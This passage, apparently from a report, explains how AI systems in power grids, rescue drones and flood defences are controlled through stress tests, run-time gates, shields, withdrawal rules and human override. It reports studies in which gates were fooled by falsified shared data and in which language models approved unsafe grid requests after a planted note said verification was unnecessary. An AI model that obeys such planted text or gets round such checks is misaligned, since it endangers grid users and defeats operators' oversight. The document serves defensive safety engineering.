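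Testers can also deliberately create difficult conditions. *Preparing for the worst* (2025) proposes separate stress tests of the European power system for short weather extremes and for variation over years or decades. A grid with enough batteries for a windless evening might still lack the backup power stations it needs for an unusually bad year.

How robust an AI agent appears in testing depends greatly on how the disturbances are chosen. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested an agent that manages congestion on a simulated grid. With random disturbances, the agent kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did without them. When a second learned program chose the disturbances, all three performance measures fell below 30% of their undisturbed values. A developer could truthfully report either result. The second test is more useful for finding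 weaknesses, though it may exaggerate the danger from ordinary weather, which isn't timed to do the most damage.

Human intuition about difficulty is also a poor guide to choosing tests. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) analyses a competition in which trained agents ran a simulated grid while an opponent attacked its lines. The best agent survived the loss of a very high-voltage line by combining switching actions in sequences that human operators would find hard to study. It then failed after another attack that a human could most probably have handled. Newer agents may be better, but testers should still include cases that look easy to people.

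**Withdrawal criteria.** Before release, the organisation can write down the conditions under which it will stop using the AI, so that nobody has to argue about them during an emergency. Choosing a threshold means balancing false withdrawals against delay. Suppose a forecaster's hourly errors normally follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 400 megawatts. A rule to withdraw it after any error larger than 1,200 megawatts in either direction would remove a forecaster that was working normally about 24 times a year. Requiring two such errors in a row would reduce this to about once in 16 years if the errors were independent. Real errors tend to persist from one hour to the next, so false withdrawals would be more common than that. The stricter requirement would also delay withdrawal by an hour when something had changed.

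Such a rule also works only if someone can measure the error promptly. Control room staff know the actual demand within minutes, while emergency managers may wait days for inspectors to confirm which houses a hurricane destroyed. For damage assessment, it makes more sense to base withdrawal on problems staff can see at once, such as misaligned outlines or images whose resolution is outside the tested range. The rule also has to specify what staff will use instead, and the organisation has to test that replacement in the same bad conditions, because that is when staff will need it.

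## Automatic limits on what the AI can do

Withdrawing a failing AI stops errors that people have already noticed. An organisation can also add a run-time gate, a check outside the AI that approves or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. A prompt telling a language model never to overload a power line is not a substitute, because nothing forces the model to obey. *Assured autonomy* makes this point and argues that an AI with more freedom to act needs more formal structure around it.

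### A complex controller proposes and a simple one decides

This division of labour long predates language models. In the simplex architecture, the system normally runs under a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the complex controller's next command could endanger the system.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow one is correct but cannot verify the fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items on a list but not add, delete or alter any, and a short test then checks whether the list is in order. If it is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces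 the fast program.

In a physical system, software often cannot tell whether a command is right, but it can more easily predict whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the others. His practical example, the Boeing 777, involves no AI. The aircraft's normal flight-control software is complex, and its secondary controller uses methods from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

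Obeying the limits at this moment is not enough. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2020 paper on the simplex architecture, distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy all the limits now, from recoverable ones, from which the simple controller can keep satisfying them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but a collision is certain. A vehicle at distance d from an obstacle, with maximum braking a, can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies

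v ≤ √(2ad)

Braking hard at 8 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 125 metres. The N-1 rule applies similar reasoning to the grid by keeping it in states where it can survive the next failure.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted this approach to controllers that learn by trial and reward. Engineers write the safety rule, for example that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, in a formal language that can express time and order. From this rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, a program calculates which actions could make a later violation unavoidable. The resulting "shield" interferes as little as possible, either giving the learned controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replacing an unsafe choice. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the controller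 as a black box.

Engineers therefore don't have to understand the neural network to assess the shield. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes, which matters if the developer retrains that controller every month. However, the simplified model has to be conservative. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the shield will intervene too late.

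For some tasks, no simple controller is good enough to serve as the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

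### Protection relays

Power grids have long had automatic limits that do not use AI. A protection relay, for example, measures the current in a line through its own sensors and compares it with a fixed setting. If the current stays above that setting for too long, the relay opens a circuit breaker. It does this whether an operator's mistake, a dispatch program or a fallen tree caused the excess current.

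A run-time gate is meant to block an order that would cause an overload, whereas a relay acts only after the current has passed the limit. A grid company needs both, because a gate checks only proposed actions, and most faults don't start with one.

The Iberian blackout showed that simple mechanisms can cause harm when they act together. A gate's limits therefore need the same scrutiny as relay settings, and that scrutiny should cover what happens when many gates block actions at once.

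### The approval rule for a grid

A gate for switching or generation orders can use the same power-flow solver that operators use for contingency analysis. Let x be the estimated state of the grid, a the proposed action, and c a single failure from the operator's list, with c = 0 meaning no failure. The gate approves a only if, for c = 0 and for every listed failure,

|fₖ(x, a, c)| ≤ Fₖ for every line k

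Vmin ≤ vⱼ(x, a, c) ≤ Vmax for every node j

where fₖ is the predicted flow on a line, Fₖ is its rating (the most it can safely carry), and vⱼ is the predicted voltage at a node. If the solver finds no solution for one of these cases, the gate rejects the action.

In the earlier example, two 500-megawatt lines supply a city. If an AI proposed shutting down a power station in the city to save money, the power delivered over the lines would rise from 480 to 560 megawatts. The proposal would pass a check of the grid as it stands but fail the full rule, because one line could not carry 560 megawatts if the other failed.

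With 2,000 failures on the list, this extra protection takes about ten seconds per proposal, because the gate has to compute 2,001 solutions at five milliseconds each. That is fast enough for advice to an operator but far too slow for a controller that has to shed load within a fraction of a second. For such a controller, engineers would have to calculate safe limits in advance for the gate to look up.

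### TwinGridShield

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built and tested a gate for language-model agents on the grid. The agent has no direct access to equipment and can submit only four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some load, or do nothing. The gate first checks that the command is well formed, with a real line or generator and numbers in the permitted range.

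It then applies the command to a copy of the network and solves a DC power flow, a simplified calculation that ignores voltages. It checks whether the network stays connected, whether lines and generators stay within their limits, and whether the command disconnects too much load in total or too much critical load. If any check fails, the gate blocks the command, lists the limits it would have broken, and refers the case to an operator or a separately certified controller. It also keeps a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so that later tampering can be detected.

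Rafy tested the gate on a standard model with 14 nodes and 20 lines. A random program, not a language model, made the proposals. In 500 trials that represented an attack, the program had an 84% chance of choosing an unsafe action.

| Check before release | Unsafe actions released in 500 attack trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Command is well formed | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

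The second row shows why checking the form of a command isn't enough, since an order to open the wrong line can be well formed. TwinGridShield also blocked none of the safe proposals, and its median decision time was 0.18 milliseconds.

The zero result shows only that the software applies its own rule correctly, because Rafy used the same network model, line ratings and limits to label actions as unsafe and to run the gate. Rafy says this and treats a different test, in which the gate's information was wrong, as the main evidence. When every line could carry 20% less than the gate assumed, the gate accepted 30% of the unsafe actions. When every line could carry 5% less, it accepted 10%. With errors of up to 20% in measured demand, it accepted 5.6%, because errors at different places partly cancelled out.

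Wrong ratings are a realistic concern, because a line can carry less on a hot, still day than on a cold, windy one. If the gate uses a rating of 100 megawatts and the true limit is 80, it will approve a flow of 90. A company could set lower ratings, but the gate would then block some safe actions whenever the original ratings were right.

The result also affects how rarely the AI must make unsafe proposals. Let p be the share of proposals that are unsafe and m the share of unsafe proposals that the gate lets through. The share of all proposals that are both unsafe and approved is then p × m. If m is 0.30, keeping that share below one in 1,000 means that no more than about one proposal in 300 can be unsafe. A company whose gate has poor data therefore still needs to test the AI.

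TwinGridShield does not check voltages or the effects of single failures, so it would approve the 560-megawatt delivery to the city. Its line ratings were artificial, and it judged one action at a time. Rafy lists most of these limits and proposes the missing checks as future work. Even so, TwinGridShield goes further than earlier systems. Rafy compared five language-model tools for power grids and found none that reported a fixed check of each action's physical effect before releasing the action. Al-Refai and colleagues likewise identify limited use of formal verification and run-time monitoring as a recurring gap across critical systems, including drones.

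A gate can also control what people see. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a design for control rooms in which the language model leaves calculation to other software, as in GridMind. The gate takes every number the operator sees directly from the solver, so the model cannot misquote a line's loading. Actions with side effects also need a person's approval.

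### A gate that shares the AI's data

Engineers often express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, so 1.05 means 5% above normal. Suppose the upper limit on a local network is 1.05, and an AI proposes letting several solar plants export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. The operator's software estimates the present voltage at 1.038, and the solver predicts a rise of 0.009. The gate adds the two and approves the proposal because the total, 1.047, is below the limit.

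An independent meter at the same place reads 1.046. If the meter is right, the voltage after the action will be 1.055, which is above the limit. The meter would not have raised an alarm before the action, since 1.046 is within the limit. The AI and the gate agreed because both used the same wrong estimate, so their agreement was not evidence that the action was safe. More precise arithmetic in the gate would not have corrected that error.

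Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how much this matters. The study is a single-author preprint based entirely on simulations of one local network with 26 solar installations. Xia hid the model of the true grid from the gates, which used a separate operator's model with its own measurements and records. Xia then tested the gates on 1,654 requests to export more solar power, all designed to leave the voltage close to its limit.

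With correct data, a conventional gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. When an attacker had falsified part of the data that the AI and the gate shared, the same gate approved 95% of unsafe requests, even though it included standard tests for bad data. A gate that also used independent readings approved 3.1%.

The improved gate starts with the ordinary check. It then reads four smart meters where the action is predicted to raise the voltage most, adds the predicted rise to each reading, and compares the totals with the limit. Finally, it carries out a quarter or half of the request and checks whether the voltage changes as predicted. Xia found that this trial step gave almost no extra protection against falsified measurements but helped when the network records were wrong.

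The gate rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them within 1% of the limit. In the voltage example, suppose an action would bring the voltage to 1.048, which is safe. The gate would reject it if even one meter read at least 0.002 too high. The simulated meters had a typical error of about 0.3%, so each would read that high roughly a quarter of the time, and each additional meter adds another chance of a false rejection. Using 16 meters instead of four cut unsafe approvals to 0.2% but raised false rejections to 37%.

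These percentages would be lower in everyday use if most requests were far from the limit, where Xia expects the meter check to reject almost nothing. Simply adding a safety margin worked much worse in the simulations. A 1% margin still let through 22% of unsafe requests during the attack and rejected every safe request in the test.

The gate approved 8% of unsafe requests when it compared the independent readings directly with the limit, and 32% when Xia fed the readings into the software that estimates the state of the grid. Both methods were set to the same target for false rejections. Readings fed into the software typically corrected only about 16% of the error at the metered points. In the example, that would move the estimate from 1.038 to about 1.039, and the gate would still approve the request.

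Independence is hard to achieve completely. The improved gate approved 20% of unsafe requests in attacks designed against it. It still approved 12% when an ordinary mistake in the records placed a solar installation on the wrong phase, one of the three live conductors that local networks usually have. The meters could not fully correct this because their own locations came from the same records. Functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 address such shared causes of failure by requiring diversity and independence, but Xia cites an experiment in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict.

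Xia also let three Claude language models make the decisions, with the meters available as a tool. The models usually read the meters without being told to, and none approved an unsafe request in full on falsified data alone. Two of the three approved unsafe requests in a few cases when a planted note said that verification was unnecessary, and the improved gate blocked those requests. When Xia gave two of the models the gate as a tool, they used it in 93% to 100% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. The gate made almost all of the remaining errors. An enforced gate is still worth having, because a company cannot know in advance which message will persuade a model to skip the check.

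These tests covered one family of models and used simulated meters that responded immediately. Xia notes that real meters take minutes to respond, so the method suits requests that aren't urgent.

### Geofences and return to base

Aircraft designers have dealt with the drawbacks of unnecessary intervention for years. Hobbs and colleagues describe a non-AI system on the F-16 fighter that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

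The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked its requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. One pilot said that a single false intervention would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to make the system wait until after an alert pilot would have acted. Control-room staff may similarly bypass a gate that often blocks good proposals.

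Rescue drones have two common limits of this kind. A geofence is a boundary, set in the drone's software, that the drone may not cross, for example around an airport or a helicopter's landing site. Return to base sends the drone home automatically when its battery runs low or its radio link fails. Both can work regardless of what the AI that assigns search areas has ordered.

A geofence has to allow for stopping distance. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that decelerates at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop. If its software checks the position every half second, the drone may travel another 7.5 metres before it brakes, so the braking threshold has to be 30 metres from the boundary. If a strong tailwind reduces its deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 45 metres in total and would cross the boundary by 15 metres.

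Battery limits fail in the same way. Suppose a drone can fly for 25 minutes and is 3 kilometres from base. At 12 metres per second in still air, the flight home takes just over four minutes and uses 17% of the battery. The software therefore sends the drone home at 27%, which leaves 10% in reserve. In a headwind of 4 metres per second, the flight uses 25%, and the drone arrives with about 2% left.

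Both limits also depend on accurate data about the drone's position. If its satellite position is wrong by 40 metres, the navigation software and the geofence will both use the wrong position, and the drone can fly into closed airspace without either detecting it. As in the voltage example, the remedy is a separate source of data, such as a ground radar.

Hobbs and colleagues note that aircraft that take off vertically can stop in a safe place when they reach the limit, while fixed-wing aircraft have to keep moving and may circle instead. A 2018 paper on drones under cyberattack, *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, applies the simplex architecture. Both controllers constantly receive sensor data and calculate commands, so the simple one can take over at once if a fault or attack pushes the drone outside its safe range.

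### Goals, unmodelled harms and dangerous refusals

A gate can check an action's effects but not its purpose. Under Rafy's rule, an order to disconnect customers can pass if it stays within the permitted amount, even when there is no electricity shortage. Rafy acknowledges that such a gate cannot determine whether an operator's objective is legitimate. The gate could require evidence of a shortage first, but someone has to think of each such condition, and an AI with the wrong goal may have many permitted ways to pursue it.

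A gate also covers only the harms in its model. A power-flow solver does not represent a repair crew on a line or a patient whose breathing machine needs mains power. In disaster response, a gate could stop an AI from sending one ambulance to two places or leaving a district without any fire engine. It could not detect that the AI had sent the ambulance to the less urgent of two calls, because the AI itself had to estimate the urgency from incomplete information.

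Rejecting an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose a line with a limit of 500 megawatts already carries 540, and the AI proposes an action that would bring it down to 510. The approval rule above rejects the action because 510 is still over the limit, which leaves the line at 540. A better rule for a grid that is already overloaded would approve any action that reduces the worst overload and creates no new one. Rafy's test with wrong ratings and measurements left out cases that started outside the limits, so it provides no evidence about them.

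There may also be no time to consult a person when the gate refuses an action. If a learned load-shedding controller proposes disconnecting the wrong districts while the grid's frequency is falling, there may be two seconds left to act. The gate then needs its own fallback, such as conventional load-shedding relays. These may choose worse districts than a good AI would, but they will stop the fall in the conditions their designers planned for.

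Flood control is harder because every option may cause damage. Suppose a reservoir receives 1,200 cubic metres of water a second, has room for another 6 million cubic metres, and can release at most 800 a second without flooding farmland downstream. An AI proposes releasing 1,000, but an automatic limit set at 800 blocks the proposal. At 800, the reservoir fills in just over four hours, and the full 1,200 then runs over the spillway towards the town. If the inflow lasts six hours, releasing 1,000 from the start would have kept the flow at that level throughout.

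A gate could avoid this mistake by comparing the predicted results of refusing an action with those of allowing it. It would need a forecast of the inflow and a judgment about how much farmland is worth flooding to protect the town. The gate would then depend on the same uncertain forecasts as the AI, and would be much harder for engineers to verify than a fixed limit.

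## Human override: authority, time and a safe state to return to

A fixed limit can block the least harmful option, as it did at the reservoir, and somebody may then have to overrule the automation. Human override is a person's authority and practical ability to stop, change or replace an automated action in time. It depends on three conditions:

- Authority: the organisation lets the person intervene without waiting for someone else's consent, and the equipment obeys.
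- Time: the person can notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out before the harm occurs.
- A safe fallback state: the condition the system goes to when the AI stops is itself safe.

A human override needs authority, time and a safe state to return to, and two of the three are not enough. Suppose an AI sets the reserve of standby power, and an engineer switches it off two hours before the evening peak. The AI's forecasts had allowed the company to hold 900 megawatts of reserve, but the older method needs 1,500, and the nearest idle power station takes four hours to start. The engineer had the authority to switch off the AI and did so in good time, but the grid will still be 600 megawatts short of reserve at the peak.

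### Approval, veto and preset limits

People can control an automated system in three ways, which match the upper three degrees of autonomy. If the system only recommends actions, people must approve them first. If it acts unless stopped, people can veto its actions. If it acts alone, people set its goals and limits beforehand and do not intervene during the event.

These arrangements differ most when the operator is busy. If an AI proposes three switching actions at once to relieve overloads, each with a two-minute deadline, and the operator needs 50 seconds to check each one, checking all three takes 150 seconds. With a veto, the third action goes ahead before the operator has finished checking it. With prior approval, it waits until the operator approves it, which is safe only if the system can tolerate the overload until then.

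Sharma and Pursiainen recommend similar arrangements for tasks in critical infrastructure. They want people to approve service restoration and network reconfiguration in advance, where a mistake could cause major harm, and to have a veto over predictive maintenance and steady operation. They accept full automation inside predefined constraints for balancing load within milliseconds, because people react too slowly. In a crisis, they want people to set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, since the trade-offs require political, legal and ethical accountability.

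This is a workable starting point, but the right arrangement for a task can change within minutes. Reconfiguring a network is routine on a mild Sunday, but after a line fails it may have to happen before an operator can read the proposal. Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between arrangements for this reason, but somebody then has to decide when to switch, during the busiest minutes of the shift. A company could set the rule beforehand, for example by moving from approval to a veto once any line passes 110% of its rating. However, people would then have less control just as the situation got worse.

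Sharma and Pursiainen also argue that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time. Nobody can take over during an event from a controller that acts in milliseconds. Such a controller can meet the requirement only between events, when engineers can inspect its record, change its limits or take it out of service.

On their reading, the EU's AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which includes, where relevant, ensuring that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and responds to the operator. These provisions mostly secure the operator's authority to intervene, while the time to do so and a safe state to return to depend on the particular grid or emergency.

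### Should a human always have the last word?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) took a stricter position in its 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, which holds that a human should always have the last word. The argument for this position can be set out in five premises:

1. AI systems will sometimes be wrong in ways their developers did not foresee.
2. A trained operator can recognise some of these errors.
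3. The operator can act before the error causes harm.
4. The operator's intervention leaves the grid safer than the AI's action would have.
5. A person has to answer for the outcome, and nobody can fairly answer for an action they had no power to prevent.

There is good evidence that AI systems make unforeseen errors. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene, for example, misaligned building outlines worsened the results far more than the developers' tests had suggested.

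To recognise an AI's error, an operator needs information that the AI lacked. An operator who hears by telephone that a switch is stuck can reject advice based on the wrong network configuration. One who sees only the AI's inputs has little basis for disagreeing, and may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that reducing human oversight of decisions can also weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations. That is a good reason to keep operators in practice, but they could do this by deciding some cases themselves, without approving every action.

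People don't have time to intervene in the operation of some equipment. NERC's standards require automatic load shedding when the grid's frequency falls too far, and nobody approves each disconnection. NERC has also found new problems that develop too quickly for people to respond. In May 2026 it issued an alert about data centres and other computing loads, with seven actions that companies must take. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, reported in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) that NERC had observed large customers cutting their demand, and significant oscillations, within seconds. This left "little or no room for real-time responses".

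One could defend the white paper by arguing that a person had the last word when they chose the relay's threshold. This is a fair defense for a conventional relay, because the engineer who sets it to 59.3 hertz knows what it will do at 59.2. It is weaker for a learned controller, because nobody chose its rules. People have the last word over such a controller only to the extent that the conventional limits around it determine the outcome.

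People can stop a correct action as well as a wrong one, so whether intervention makes a system safer has to be established for each system. The premise about responsibility supports giving people real control but does not determine when they should use it. An engineer can exercise that control in advance by setting a limit, and can still be held responsible for its effects months later.

"Always" is therefore too strong. The argument works for a topology recommender that leaves several minutes for a decision, if the operator has independent information and the grid can safely stay as it is. It does not work for frequency control, where the equivalent of the last word is the authority to set the controller's limits and to remove the controller before the next event.

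### How much time a person has

A person can override an action only if

t(detect) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

where t(harm) is the time from the start of the problem until serious harm. Carrying out the decision often takes longest. Suppose a line with a limit of 500 megawatts carries 540, and its protection will disconnect it after ten minutes. The operator notices within 30 seconds, takes two minutes to find the cause and one minute to choose a remedy. The remedy is to move 80 megawatts of generation elsewhere, half of which comes off this line, and the power stations can change their output by 10 megawatts a minute. The action alone takes eight minutes, and the total is eleven and a half, which is too late.

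An AI that found the cause immediately would cut the total to nine and a half minutes. The operator would then succeed, but only if they took no more than 30 seconds to question the AI's diagnosis.

Real overloads can develop at about this pace. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line. Overloads began to increase a couple of minutes later, after an unexpected drop in generation, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Operators might have been able to use a prepared remedy, but they would have had little time to work one out.

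Rescue drones leave people less time to intervene. If two drones fly towards each other, each at 15 metres per second, and detect each other at 150 metres, they are five seconds from a collision. Each needs 22.5 metres to stop, so they have to start braking within three and a half seconds. A coordinator who supervises several drones could easily be looking at a different one during that time.

In an evacuation, people have hours to act, but moving everyone out takes most of that time. If a town's 60,000 people leave in 24,000 cars on roads that carry 2,000 cars an hour, the evacuation takes 12 hours. If forecasters expect the flood in 18 hours, officials have six hours to check an AI's plan and issue the order. If they take eight, 4,000 cars carrying 10,000 people will still be in the town when the water arrives.

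| Event | Time available | Source of the figure | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency falls after a 60-hertz grid loses 5% of its generation | Just under 2 seconds until load shedding starts | Earlier calculation, H = 4 seconds | Preset limits |
| Two drones approach head-on | 3.5 seconds to start braking | Calculation with assumed speeds | Preset limits |
| Voltage rises in Spain, April 2025 | 19 seconds between the first two major losses of generation | ENTSO-E | Preset limits |
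| Line overloads, Czech Republic, July 2025 | A couple of minutes before overloads grew | ENTSO-E | Veto, or approval of a prepared remedy |
| Flood evacuation | 6 hours to approve a plan | Calculation with assumed traffic | Prior approval |

### Twenty-six seconds in Spain and Portugal

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a well-documented case of people having the authority to act but no time to do so. It involved conventional equipment, and the investigators did not attribute it to AI. A panel of 49 experts, led by specialists from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected, published its final report in March 2026. The panel's press presentation, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes most of the sequence of events, and the trade publication Enlit reports the last step.

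| Time | Event | Seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco are open | 24 |
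| 12:33:23 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the system collapses | 26 |

The underlying problem was high voltage. Operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. If such a plant absorbs 20 units while generating 100 megawatts, it absorbs only 10 after cutting its output to 50. The voltage then rises, even if it was already too high. As the voltage rose in Spain, protection systems disconnected more generators. These stopped absorbing reactive power too, which raised the voltage further.

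Spain also had shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them manually. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of them shortly before, when the voltage was low. Power Magazine notes that reconnecting them required decisions and processing time that the operators did not have. The problem was also hard to detect because, according to pv magazine, operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied.

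The panel found no single root cause. Besides the manual reactors and the fixed ratios, it identified conventional power stations that did not control voltage effectively, protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the system, and a small margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators disconnect. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, while Portugal's limit was 420. The panel stressed that its report does not assign liability.

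Human intervention had also contributed to the collapse. Spanish and French operators had followed an agreed procedure to stop oscillations (back-and-forth swings in power and voltage across the network). The procedure worked, but it reduced the flow on some lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. The voltage was still within its permitted range then. The operators had the authority and time to act, but their intervention left the grid closer to a different failure.

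Automatic protection disconnected the generators, and some of that protection had unsuitable settings. Automatic load shedding also started but could not stop the collapse, because it was designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers helps in a shortage but does not lower an excessive voltage. This evidence does not support the conclusion that automatic systems would have prevented the blackout if people had not intervened.

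Even the European scale for classifying incidents is suited to slower events. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a partial copy of the final report on a Spanish legal blog, reports that the voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times its reference value for 16 seconds. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so it did not count this episode.

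The first large voltage variations began at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. People could have used that time to connect more equipment or widen the safety margin, if they had known what was coming. After 12:32:57 the outcome depended almost entirely on settings that engineers and regulators had chosen long before. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the technology for the recommended remedies as ready to deploy. One of those remedies, faster voltage control, does not require AI.

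### A storm surge barrier that closes by itself

Designers may exclude people from a decision even when there is time to involve them. The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam closes based on forecasts, so a duty officer would normally have time to consider the order, but its designers gave the decision to software. The control system, BOS, is conventional software, not AI. It uses weather forecasts, measured water levels and flood simulations to decide when to close two floating gates, each 210 metres long, across the waterway to the port.

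*Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, reports that the barrier's designers found that human decisions in critical situations reduced reliability. Operators might be tempted to delay closing the barrier, because closing it stops ships from reaching the port and the forecast may turn out to be wrong.

A figure credited to the contractor puts human error at one in every 1,000 decisions. In *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Mooyaart (2025) instead describes 1 in 1,000 as the highest permitted probability that the whole barrier would fail to close when needed. The contractor chose full automation as a way to meet that requirement. The requirement is not a measurement of how often people make mistakes, but the two figures are compatible. If a person made one error in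 1,000 decisions, the decision to close would use up the entire allowance and leave nothing for faults in pumps, valves or software.

BOS has safety integrity level 4, the highest in IEC 61508. Goorden and colleagues give a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of failing to close or open when it should. This is a hundred times stricter than the limit for the whole barrier, so it presumably applies only to the control system. To help meet it, the developers in the 1990s specified the software's functions and data in Z, a mathematical notation, and used a model checker called Spin to verify the order in which the functions ran. They did not formalise the rules for when and how to operate the barrier.

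Goorden and colleagues later used a different method, translating those written rules into 19 component models and 95 requirements, such as "the dock doors may open only when the water in the dock has fully risen". A program then took seconds to calculate a controller that permits only behaviour that meets all the requirements. The controlled system has about eight million possible states.

The guarantee depends on correct requirements, and the researchers initially got one wrong. They assumed that BOS had to wait for the harbour control centre to confirm a message before it raised the water in the docks. Experts on the system corrected them, explaining that if no confirmation arrives within a set time, BOS issues a warning and continues. This means a person who is busy or unreachable cannot delay a closure. The documentation also did not make clear whether BOS could order the water lowered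 before it had finished rising, which matters to anyone who wants to reverse a closure halfway.

Full automation did not make the barrier as reliable as planned. Experts at Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs it, questioned the original estimate, and the consultancy NRG then repeated the analysis. In 2003 NRG estimated that the barrier would fail to close about once in ten requests, a hundred times the design limit. The designers had assumed one failure probability for all the software tasks together. NRG assigned one to each task, and even the lowest of these was higher than the designers' total. If 20 tasks each failed once in 10,000 requests, for example, software alone would cause about one failure in 500.

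The designers had also assumed a safety organisation of a high standard, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up. Although people no longer made the decision, the barrier still depended on them to maintain and test it.

Rijkswaterstaat then relaxed the limit to 1 in 100, after a study found that this would require raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. To meet the new limit, it introduced maintenance based on risk and made human recovery an official part of the closing procedure, so that a standby team could repair hardware or software faults during a closure. If the automatic closure fails with probability p and the team corrects a share r of the failures in time, the barrier fails with probability

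p(1 − r)

With p = 0.1, the team has to correct nine out of ten failures to reach 1 in 100. If better maintenance reduces p to 0.03, correcting two out of three is enough. The team needs tools, access and practice to do this, but it does not need to decide whether the barrier should close.

Mooyaart counts this human role among the crucial improvements already made. Even with it, the barrier often missed the relaxed limit in later assessments. Rijkswaterstaat added another way to control the ballast system, which fills the gates with water to sink them. Its own reliability experts still say that the assessment omits important kinds of failure and is too poor to validate.

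The barrier closed for a storm for the first time in November 2007 and again in January 2018. Two successful closures are weak evidence of a low failure rate, because a barrier that fails on one request in ten would still have an 81% chance of closing both times. Supporting a limit of 1 failure in 100 requests requires roughly 300 trials without a failure, which would take about 300 years at one test closure a year.

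The Maeslant barrier is therefore good evidence that people can be more useful repairing an automatic process than approving it. It is weaker evidence that software makes better decisions, because nobody has run the same barrier with people making them. BOS also follows rules that people wrote and can read. A learned model would be tested by just as few storms, and it would not have rules that an engineer could check one by one.

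### When stopping is not safe

Rotterdam also shows why a fallback state needs careful design. An open barrier lets in the storm surge, while a closed one traps river water behind it. In some storms the gates have to float up again to release that water before closing a second time. Neither position is safe throughout a storm, so a button that froze the barrier in place could cause a flood.

The older Hollandsche IJssel barrier has a simpler fallback. Its gates hang above the water and can close by gravity without external power. The design also placed a second gate behind the first in case one failed. The barrier was finished in 1958, but the second gate was not added until 1976, so for 18 years the barrier lacked the backup its safety argument relied on.

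Returning to the previous arrangement may also be the wrong fallback for AI. Suppose an AI reverses lanes on a motorway to speed up an evacuation. If the system restores the normal lane directions as soon as someone stops the AI, cars leaving the town could meet others driving towards it. The safer fallback is to keep the lanes as they are until police have cleared them.

A fallback that depends on people can disappear gradually. California's maintenance-request agents process more than 500 requests a night in under eight minutes. If a person needed five minutes for each request, the work would take almost 42 hours, or more than five eight-hour shifts. A company that had reassigned the staff who could do this work could still switch off the agents, but it could not finish the requests by morning. It would need a reduced procedure, perhaps one that checks only the requests affecting the most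 important lines and postpones the rest.

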